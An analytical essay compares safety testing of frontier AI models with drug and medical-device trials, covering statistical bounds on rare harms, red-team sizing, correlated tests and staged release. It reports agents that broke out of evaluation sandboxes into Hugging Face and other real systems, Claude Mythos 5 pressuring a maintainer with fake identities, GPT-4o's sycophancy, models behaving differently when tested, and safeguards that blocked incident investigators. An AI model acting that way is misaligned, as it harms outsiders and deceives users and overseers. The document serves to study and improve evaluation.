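A small test can still be useful for a common harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100. The same result on all of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would bound the rate at 1 in 174. But a model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur wants developers to publish the bound, which would cost them nothing, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

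### Why drug trials miss rare reactions

In its guidance, the FDA expects about 1,500 people to have taken a typical new drug before approval, and accepts 100 of them taking it for a full year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the FDA concludes only that the one-year rate of such reactions is probably no more than 3%.

In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, the studies before licensing had found no link with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Once the vaccine was in general use, researchers found about one extra case per 10,000 babies, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

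*Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* recounts that the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 babies. If half the babies in a trial got the vaccine, the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, just enough to exclude a risk like RotaShield's. The real analysis had to compare two groups, because unvaccinated babies get intussusception too. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later studies in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 babies. A risk that small would cause less than one extra case among 30,000 vaccinated babies.

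Even these trials would have been far too small to reliably detect the blood clots that followed AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* gives a reporting rate of 6.5 per million recipients in Europe. If that were the true rate, a trial would need about 460,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### Three thousand well-funded attackers

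*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (Schons, 2024) proposed sizing tests of misuse in the same way. Max Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, wrote that developers typically ask three to ten experts to try to get a dangerous ability out of a model. He objected that if they fail, another equally skilled team might still succeed. He would have many separate teams make the attempt, so that a developer could say how rarely a team with given skills and money succeeds. Unlike an uplift trial, this test doesn't need a group without the model, because it only counts successes.

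He sorts attackers by resources into five levels taken from the research organisation RAND, from amateurs with about $1,000 to states with $1 billion. He assumes a number of groups at each level and asks for three clean attempts per group. For 100,000 amateurs that means 300,000 attempts, which he thinks is feasible because an online jailbreaking game called Gandalf had already attracted more than a million sessions. At the middle level, he assumes 1,000 groups with about $1 million each, so testing would take 3,000 attempts and cost about $3 billion, compared with his estimate of about $30 million for a drug trial of similar size. He leaves out the top level because anyone with $1 billion could build their own frontier model.

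A developer would pay the full $3 billion only if the model passed. If one group in ten could succeed, and the attempts ran one after another, the first success would on average take ten attempts and cost $10 million.

But a pass would provide less assurance than one might expect for the price, because the test could not exclude a success rate of 1 in 1,000. If all 1,000 groups tried, the chance of at least one success at that rate would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Cutting that chance to 1% would require a bound of about 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 attempts and cost $300 billion. Schons points out that many of the groups would never try. If only ten did, the original 3,000 attempts would be enough to limit the chance to 1%. The number of groups that would try therefore matters as much as the test result, and it is much harder to measure.

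### Attempts that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each attempt adds new information and that nobody learns from anyone else's. The groups in Schons's test work separately, but outside the test, a group that finds a way past the safeguards may publish or sell it. The chance that somebody succeeds would still be 63%, but if everyone else could copy the method, the expected number of successes would rise from one to about 630.

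Attempts within a test can also depend on each other. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Testers in Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If each campaign took 20 hours, that would amount to about 50 trials, and the upper bound on a campaign's success rate would be 6%.

Fixed sets of prompts have a similar problem, because they often contain many variations on one template. With 3,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the formula for clusters gives a factor of 3.4. The prompts then provide as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

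In the extreme case, all the tests pass or fail together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that clean results after the first then add no confidence. They also consider an assessor of a nuclear safety system who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As clean results accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises for a while, then falls towards zero. This can happen because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy, or that whoever scores them is missing the failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found an exception for systems that may have no faults at all. That possibility is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a frontier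 model.

### One flaw in every copy

Patients' bodies differ, so a drug may harm only one person in 10,000. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that gets past the safeguards on one copy will probably work on the others. Running the same prompts on 3,000 copies therefore provides little more information than running them repeatedly on one.

Strigini (2025) uses airliners to illustrate the effect of a shared flaw. Suppose 90% of new aircraft types have an accident on one flight in 10 million, but 10% turn out to be bad and have one on every hundredth flight. The risk of flying on a new type is then

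0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

Almost all of the accident risk comes from the possibility that the whole aircraft type is bad. A bad type has only a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without an accident, so 300 safe flights reduce the chance that the type is bad from 10% to about 0.5%. An AI model whose flaw appears only after a particular sequence of requests is harder to show to be safe, because ordinary use may never trigger the flaw.

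Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so their test results may not carry over to normal use.

### Rare harms of very different sizes

An upper limit on how often a harm happens doesn't limit the total damage. Suppose a million uses lead to 1,000 harms that cost $1,000 each, for a total of $1 million. If one of those harms instead cost $10 billion, the total would be about 10,000 times as large. A test with no failures gives no information about how costly a failure would be.

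Kaur would set the amount of evidence required by how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might think a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and consider releasing it at the higher rate 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. By Kaur's formula, the regulator should want about 9,200 trials with no harm. If the mistake were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number would only double, because it grows with the logarithm of that ratio. Rarity has a much larger effect, since a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. The worst disasters are hard to test for mainly because even a tiny chance of them is too high, so the trials have to rule out very low rates.

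### Testing where failures are likely

A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by dividing cases into groups and choosing how many to test from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose, as before, that one session in 10,000 is a real attempt at misuse. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would probably contain none. If the developer instead tested 3,000 realistic attempts and the safeguards stopped them all, it could bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 attempts, and so at 1 in 10 million sessions. Getting the same bound by random sampling would take 30 million sessions without a failure.

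This works only if the developer knows roughly how common misuse is and can imitate it. Splitting the 3,000 attempts among ten kinds of attack would leave 300 for each, enough to show only that each kind's failure rate is below 1 in 100. Kaur compared two public collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks may differ from both, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Developers have examples in their logs, which they can use to design tests as well as to catch attackers.

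Searching deliberately for the worst case can be more efficient still. Suppose a team's attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is safe. In Kaur's example, a developer using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to get as much evidence. But if the attack also succeeded 85% of the time against a safe model, a failure would be very weak evidence of safety. To learn how good its attackers are, a developer has to test them on a model known to have the dangerous ability, much as the lung tool's makers needed X-rays with confirmed cancers.

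The rule of three ignores the information in near misses, such as a request that a model refuses 999 times and answers once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that a model would answer each request in a small sample, then used the ten highest chances to predict the highest in a much larger sample. They found that an adjusted version of the highest chance rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model to 100 times as many people. However, the study's simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and the method can't account for kinds of request missing from the sample.

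### Limiting exposure at each stage

Some harms are so rare that only large-scale use can provide enough evidence about them. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average American driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem this creates, in which a company can't justify deploying the cars without evidence that it can get only by deploying them.

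Staged release breaks the circle by limiting how much harm can occur while the evidence accumulates. If n uses have gone well and the developer allows m more of the same kind, the rule of three puts the expected number of harms among them at no more than

3m/n

If each stage is ten times the size of the clean stage before it, the expected number of harms per stage could therefore be as high as 30. To keep that number to one, each stage could add only a third as many uses as had already occurred without harm. Getting from 3,000 uses to a million would then take 21 stages.

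A developer with good reasons to trust the product beforehand can go faster. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much faster. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and suppose the next period will contain k times as much use as has already gone well. The chance of a mishap in that period is at most the largest value of

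(1 − P)(s − sᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)s)

where s is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period unharmed. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have escaped notice so far but common enough to strike soon. If P is 92%, a developer can allow five times as much further use and keep the chance of a mishap below 5%. If P is 50%, it can allow only a fifth as much.

Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A developer might therefore use it to justify expanding a release from 1% to 5% of randomly chosen accounts, but not from Glasswing's vetted partners to the general public. A single mishap in the early stages would also remove the confidence the calculation provides.

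Capping use also works much better for some harms than for others. The table compares harms that each affect one person with a harm that spreads by itself, such as a computer worm or an engineered virus.

| | 10,000 uses | 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected separate harms, at 1 per 1,000 uses | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a spreading harm starts, at 1 per 1,000 uses | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
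| Chance that a spreading harm starts, at 1 per million uses | 1% | 63% |

The cap prevents 99% of the separate harms. At the same rate, it does almost nothing to prevent the spreading harm, because one start is enough. The cap helps if a start is very rare, but the developer can't tell from 3,000 clean trials which of the last two rows applies.

The cap on users also doesn't limit the damage once a worm is loose. If each infected computer infects two more, a single one leads to about two million infections after 20 rounds. The size of the outbreak then depends on how many computers remain vulnerable. If defenders had already fixed 60% of them, each infection would cause only 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak would die out after about five infections. Early access for defenders can therefore reduce the damage, provided they have time to make the repairs before the model or its methods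 reach an attacker.

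## Harms that nobody specified in advance

A run of clean tests puts an upper limit on the estimated rate of a harm only if someone checked each test for that harm. Researchers in medical trials therefore rely on pre-specified harms, which they name, define and decide how to measure before testing starts. Makers of imaging AI derive this list from the product's intended use. Frontier models have no such intended use, which is the most serious objection to testing them like medical devices.

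### From intended use to stopping rules

For the imagined lung cancer tool, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The tool reorders chest X-rays from family doctors, and a radiologist still reads every one.
2. It can therefore affect only the patients on that list, by changing when a radiologist looks at their X-ray and how carefully.
3. So there are only a few hazards. A patient with cancer may wait longer because the tool didn't flag the X-ray. A patient with a different urgent problem may wait behind a false alarm. A radiologist may skim the unflagged images.
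4. Each hazard suggests an endpoint, such as the number of days until the report or the number of cancers that radiologists miss among unflagged X-rays.
5. The endpoints determine how many patients a trial needs and when to stop it. The pilot hospital agreed to stop if any patient with cancer waited more than a week because of the tool.

A change in the first step affects all the others. LungIMPACT needed about 88,000 X-rays because so few of its patients had cancer. If the tool were meant for a clinic where 3% of patients had lung cancer, about 17,700 X-rays would be enough.

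The developer of a frontier model can't specify its intended use in advance, because users decide what the model is for with each request. The developer also can't identify everyone the model might affect, because an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software, may affect people its user has never heard of.

In practice, developers start at the third step. They list dangers that worry experts or have already caused trouble, and then continue as usual. Active Site's trial of laboratory novices had a registered endpoint, a planned sample size and blind scoring, although nobody had defined an intended use for the models. So frontier models can clearly be tested for particular harms, but nobody can tell when the list of harms is complete. The lung tool's makers may overlook a hazard, but they can at least go through everyone the tool affects and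 ask what could go wrong.

General safety standards also tell organisations to start with intended use. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI must look beyond it to unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell see a problem in defining the product, even before defining its intended use. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, but a customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools. Either change may make the model more dangerous, so it is unclear when a modified model needs its own approval. These modifications also make the evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. If 50 companies each modify a model and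 report two incidents, a regulator has 100 reports but can't assume that any two concern the same fault.

This objection is weaker for models that only the developer runs, because the developer knows which version answered each request. It applies fully to models with downloadable weights.

Deep uncertainty about the harms is harder to deal with. Drug regulators can estimate the risk of liver damage. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Tests still help there, because 3,000 trials without a listed harm limit its rate, even if nobody could estimate that rate beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may be worse still, because nobody has imagined some of the possible events. Trials provide no information about a harm that nobody was scoring.

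People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter and Ezell, following Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, has the same weakness, since testers try only the attacks they can think of. Carpenter's early draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that regulators may need "a kind of speculative pathology", in which imagining scenarios matters at least as much as estimating their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell sensibly add that being able to imagine a catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

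Carpenter and Ezell also worry that harm from AI may spread across borders. A country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients. If a dangerous model is available in one country, its neighbours' approval systems may do little to protect them. They therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

Carpenter and Ezell don't claim to have shown that approval can't work. In 1906, American drug law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, but not block them beforehand. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and particular crises forced lawmakers to act. AI regulation could develop the same way, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning so slowly is dangerous because the first really severe harm may be hard to recover from.

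### Four ways to miss a harm

Tests can miss a harm for at least four reasons, which need different remedies:

- Nobody imagined it. Repeating the same tests won't help, so somebody has to watch for anything odd.
- Somebody imagined it, but nobody measured it. The developer needs to add an endpoint, which may be cheap.
- Somebody caused it on purpose. The developer needs skilled people to attack the product, and has to repeat the exercise as real attackers learn.
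- It fell on people who never used the product. The developer has to look beyond its users, who may be perfectly satisfied.

Medicine helps least with deliberate misuse. As Schons points out in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, researchers design drug trials to detect harm to the people who take the drug, not to find out whether someone could use it against others. He advises the AI industry to look elsewhere for guidance on misuse.

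He also writes that drug development has little or no history of harming people who aren't customers. This is slightly too generous, because antibiotic resistance harms people who never took the antibiotic, and an ordinary trial of a new antibiotic doesn't measure that harm.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty, well before they released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered people and also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

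The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People had imagined the harm of sycophancy but had not measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require updates to pass any test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. Results from tests on stored prompts and a small A/B test looked good.

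A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because it would have narrowed the confidence interval around a misleading number. An X-ray tool's sensitivity falls when it misses cancers, but the updated GPT-4o's harmful flattery may well have raised its ratings, since people often like being agreed with.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. Fixing endpoints in advance normally stops a company from explaining away bad results, but here good results on the chosen endpoints gave OpenAI a reason to discount a warning about something else. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over concerns it can't fully quantify, even when A/B tests look good.

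OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Customers had found this new use themselves, and nobody had to test it or apply for permission first.

### Tests that reached outsiders

Tests on stored X-rays can't hurt a patient, which is a good reason to do them first. Tests inside an AI company can affect outsiders, even though they can seem equally harmless. In July 2026, two evaluations of hacking ability affected people and organisations that had no part in them.

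During an OpenAI evaluation, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an environment it had considered highly isolated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents reached internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

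OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach about a week after it happened. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later counted about 700 agents that had taken part.

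The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its incident a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an evaluation with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

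Anthropic found four more cases in its own records. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that should have had no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so waiting for the victims to complain would not have worked.

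| Evaluation | Outsiders affected | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and owners of four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI about a week later |
| AISI | A software project and people connected with it | AISI, on the fourth day |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Owners of the systems that the models reached | Anthropic, up to seven months later |

A slower release would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened during evaluations, not public use. OpenAI never intended to release its prototype. The danger depended on what the agents could access, so developers need a gate before testing as well as before release. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses follow much the same principle.

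AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, having weighed and accepted the risk for earlier models. It didn't reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved, and it didn't foresee that agents would target real people.

This harm occurred often enough to be found without thousands of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one with such actions. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used material that an earlier one had left behind, and the conditions were unusual, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary use. Still, a short rehearsal on a simulated internet would probably have exposed the problem if somebody had been checking for it.

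Asking the model how it would probably behave would not have been an adequate substitute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A written test of whether it could recognise the harm might therefore have given false reassurance.

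The break-in also revealed a harm caused by the safeguards on other models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked their requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights they could run on their own computers. In Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's safeguards triggered, a blocked request during a cyberattack counts the same as one during routine coding, although blocking the first could do far more damage.

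### Rofecoxib and off-label use

Supporters of the medical comparison can reply that unplanned-for harms also occur in medicine. The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The main endpoint was serious stomach and upper bowel problems, and patients on rofecoxib had about half as many as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. But by the final count, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

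The two groups were almost the same size, so the ratio of the rates was about 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 14.6. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group to test this, and Merck kept selling the drug.

A later trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths from returning. Of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

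Neither trial had heart attacks as its main endpoint, but both detected the danger because they recorded other illnesses in both groups. Individual reports from doctors would have been much less useful, because heart attacks are common in older people and one more doesn't look like a drug reaction. So the reply is right that a trial with an incomplete list of endpoints can still detect unexpected harms, provided that it has a comparison group and somebody records what happens in both groups.

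Both trials also tested uses that the FDA hadn't approved at the time. Merck had a commercial reason to pay for such trials, because a drug company generally can't advertise a drug for an unapproved use. OpenAI didn't have to run a trial before millions of people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

Doctors in the United States can also lawfully prescribe a drug outside its authorised use, and they often do. In 2001, this off-label use accounted for about one in five prescriptions for widely used drugs. Schons describes it as a legal grey zone that people approach with extreme caution, which doesn't fit US practice.

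Medicine keeps better track of what happens when a product is put to a new use. A patient who takes a drug off-label has a doctor who knows what they are taking, and usually a medical record that shows whether they later fell ill. When someone finds a new use for a chatbot, the developer may have no record beyond the conversation.

Rofecoxib is also a relatively easy case, because doctors know how to diagnose heart attacks and only the people taking the drug were at risk. Even so, it was on the market for five years, and millions of people took it, before it was withdrawn. A harm that spreads from person to person would have to be caught sooner.

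### Recording everything that goes wrong

Drug trials record every adverse event, expected or not. Developers could do the same for frontier models without first listing every hazard. The drawback is false alarms. If researchers compare 200 kinds of event between trial groups at the usual 5% significance level and the product has no effect, about ten will show a significant difference by chance.

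The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The table gives the smallest numbers of cases at which a doubling in the rate of one event would count as significant, assuming two equal groups and that the product causes the doubling.

| Kinds of event compared | Cases without the product | Cases with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 12 | 24 |
| 200 | 42 | 84 |
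| 70,000 | 77 | 154 |

Medical researchers classify adverse events with MedDRA, a dictionary of more than 70,000 terms. Even if they compared every term, they would need only about six times as many cases as if they had named the right event in advance. This is a strong argument for open-ended recording, especially for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

However, the dictionary is itself a list, which doctors built from long experience of illness and which covers most of what can go wrong with a human body. Nobody has anything comparable for a general-purpose model, whose harms might include a bad divorce settlement, a stolen database or a town's loss of trust in its newspaper.

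Anthropic's search for incidents had a milder form of this problem. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, from evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August it found another incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search should have included but had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious.

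The wider search is good evidence about that kind of incident. But the first pass looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed sycophancy. A company that keeps full records can check them later for other kinds of harm, but only if somebody thinks to look.

OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that wasn't on the list, so open-ended observation can work before release too, but only if a vague warning is enough to delay a launch while somebody investigates.

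### Narrowing the model until it can be tested

Schons accepts that general-purpose models are very hard to test, and concludes that developers should make them less general. Many drug candidates show promise against several diseases, but a company can market a drug only for the patients in whom it has collected convincing evidence. He suggests training a model only on code, say, or only on biology, so that the developer has fewer dangers to test for.

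Narrowing a model's use could restore the missing first step. A model that only translates hospital discharge letters has identifiable users, and its makers could list most of what might go wrong, such as a mistranslated dose. Schons's proposal is a good one for products like that.

Limiting a model to narrow abilities works less well for the models that cause most concern. A model trained purely on code might still be very good at hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. The agents in the July evaluations also had narrow tasks, and did harm through the way they pursued them. Narrow models would be at a commercial disadvantage, because a customer might need ten of them to replace one general model. If the weights were downloadable, someone could train the missing abilities back in.

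Limiting a model's access seems more promising than limiting its knowledge. If an agent can open only one company's billing system, the developer can list the people it might affect, even if the model was also trained on every virology textbook. That restores the second step without the first. But this works only if the limit holds, and the isolation failed in OpenAI's supposedly isolated environment.

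### Naming the kind of harm

A developer can also specify a broad category of harm without predicting how it will happen. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under American aviation guidance, the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit covers faults that no engineer has thought of. But it still depends on intended use, because engineers know roughly what happens in an hour of flight, while an hour with a chatbot could involve almost anything.

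Frontier developers have mostly defined their categories by ability. A capability threshold is a level of skill, in hacking for example, at which the developer must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely or severe. These thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that don't appear in a model's performance. The GPT-4o update, for example, could make the model more sycophantic without making it any better at a dangerous task.

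For agents, a better category would be any unauthorised action on a system outside the test. This covers all the incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, whatever the technique or victim. Software could check much of it automatically, and a single violation could stop the evaluation. AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope. The rule would be harder to apply after release, when users want agents to contact strangers' websites and message people who haven't consented.

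Harms to users are even harder to define this way. A definition such as "leaves people worse off" would cover sycophancy, but nobody can count cases without choosing a measure. Surveying both halves of an A/B test about their sleep, work and relationships might reveal a small change that affected everyone. But if an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a survey of 100,000 people would include only about ten of those harmed, and the average answer would hardly change.

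## Evaluating products that change or accept any request

The FDA built its device system around products with a fixed version and a fixed function, so a company tests and sells one version for one intended use. Frontier models have neither a fixed version nor a fixed function, and the same is becoming true of some medical devices. The agency has a working procedure for devices that change, but it has only published ideas and asked for comments on devices that accept almost any request.

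### Planning changes in advance

According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, most radiology AI that the FDA has cleared is locked, meaning its parameters stay the same until the developer retrains it, retests it and releases the new version. A significant change normally needs a new clearance as well. However, a company can describe planned changes beforehand in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

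*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical plan for the lung cancer tool.

| Part | What the lung tool's plan might contain |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on images from new makes of X-ray machine. The tool still only reorders the list, for the same kind of patient. |
| Test protocol | At each of three new hospitals, the new version must catch at least 85% of cancers, and no more than three percentage points fewer than the old version. |
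| Impact assessment | A version that flags more X-rays makes everyone else wait longer, so the company checks the share flagged before release. |

The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, have updated their software under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the old one in patient subgroups.

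Requiring both comparisons is sensible. Three updates that each lost three points would lower the lung tool's sensitivity from 92% to 83%, but the third would fail because it falls below the fixed floor of 85%.

A plan should also limit how often the company can reuse its test images. Suppose the company tests ten retrained versions that each catch 90% of cancers but make different mistakes. On a test with 200 cancers, the best of the ten would typically score about 93% through luck alone.

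These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a company defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

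A plan covers only the changes the company foresaw, and the FDA expects them to stay within the device's intended use. Engineers can work out what to test from a plan to retrain on images from new machines, but not from a plan to train a more capable general-purpose model.

### Trials of software that keeps changing

Under a change control plan, a company still moves from one frozen version to the next. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose trials in which the system changes while clinicians are using it. They call this dynamic deployment and designed it mainly for large language models.

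The trial tests the model together with its users, interface and update procedure. Staff monitor signals such as how many patients return to hospital within 30 days, how long doctors spend on each note, and what experts think of the output. In response, they might retrain the model, replace it with another company's, rewrite its instructions or teach users to ask better questions. A control group can continue without the system.

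Rosenthal and colleagues find a precedent in early drug trials that use continual reassessment. After each patient's result, a statistical model updates its estimate of how toxic each dose is, and doctors use it to choose the next patient's dose. Researchers have run these trials for more than 30 years, so regulators wouldn't need entirely new methods.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the drug doesn't change. Doctors can still learn something from the third patient's reaction about the risk of giving the thirtieth the same dose. When the product changes, a result from January may be of little use in judging the version in use in December. Suppose a system keeps the rate of some harm 20% below the control group's for nine months, and then a bad update raises it to 30% above the control group's for the last three. Over the year, the trial would show 7.5% less harm than in the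 control group, even though the version that patients would get next is dangerous.

If a product changes during a trial, researchers can keep the control group going throughout and report the results for each version separately, but this takes far more patients. Another option is a platform trial, in which several versions share one control group and researchers add or drop versions during the trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends adaptive platform trials, along with a standing process for deciding when a change is large enough to need a new formal evaluation.

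*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an update may also put the trial's own patients at risk before anyone has validated the new version. A few days of shadow deployment before each update would catch the most obvious faults.

Rosenthal and colleagues expect their method to help less with image-based diagnosis, which is a predictable task, than with something like writing notes. They also accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without a human. So imaging AI can mostly stay locked, and the products that most need a new kind of trial are the ones that resemble frontier models.

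### Which evidence survives an update

MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, tested one version of its software throughout. It began enrolling women in 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table converts some durations into doublings at that rate.

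| | Duration | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, from first participant to main result | Nearly 5 years | 16 |
| FDA change control plans, from discussion paper to final guidance | More than 5 years | About 19 |
| Active Site's trial of laboratory novices, from start to publication | 8 months | 2 |
| Glasswing's announcement to Fable 5's general release | 9 weeks | 0.6 |

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and programs that read mammograms don't improve nearly this fast. A five-year trial is slow but still useful for breast screening. A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model this month can't wait five years, and the model would be obsolete by the time the trial ended.

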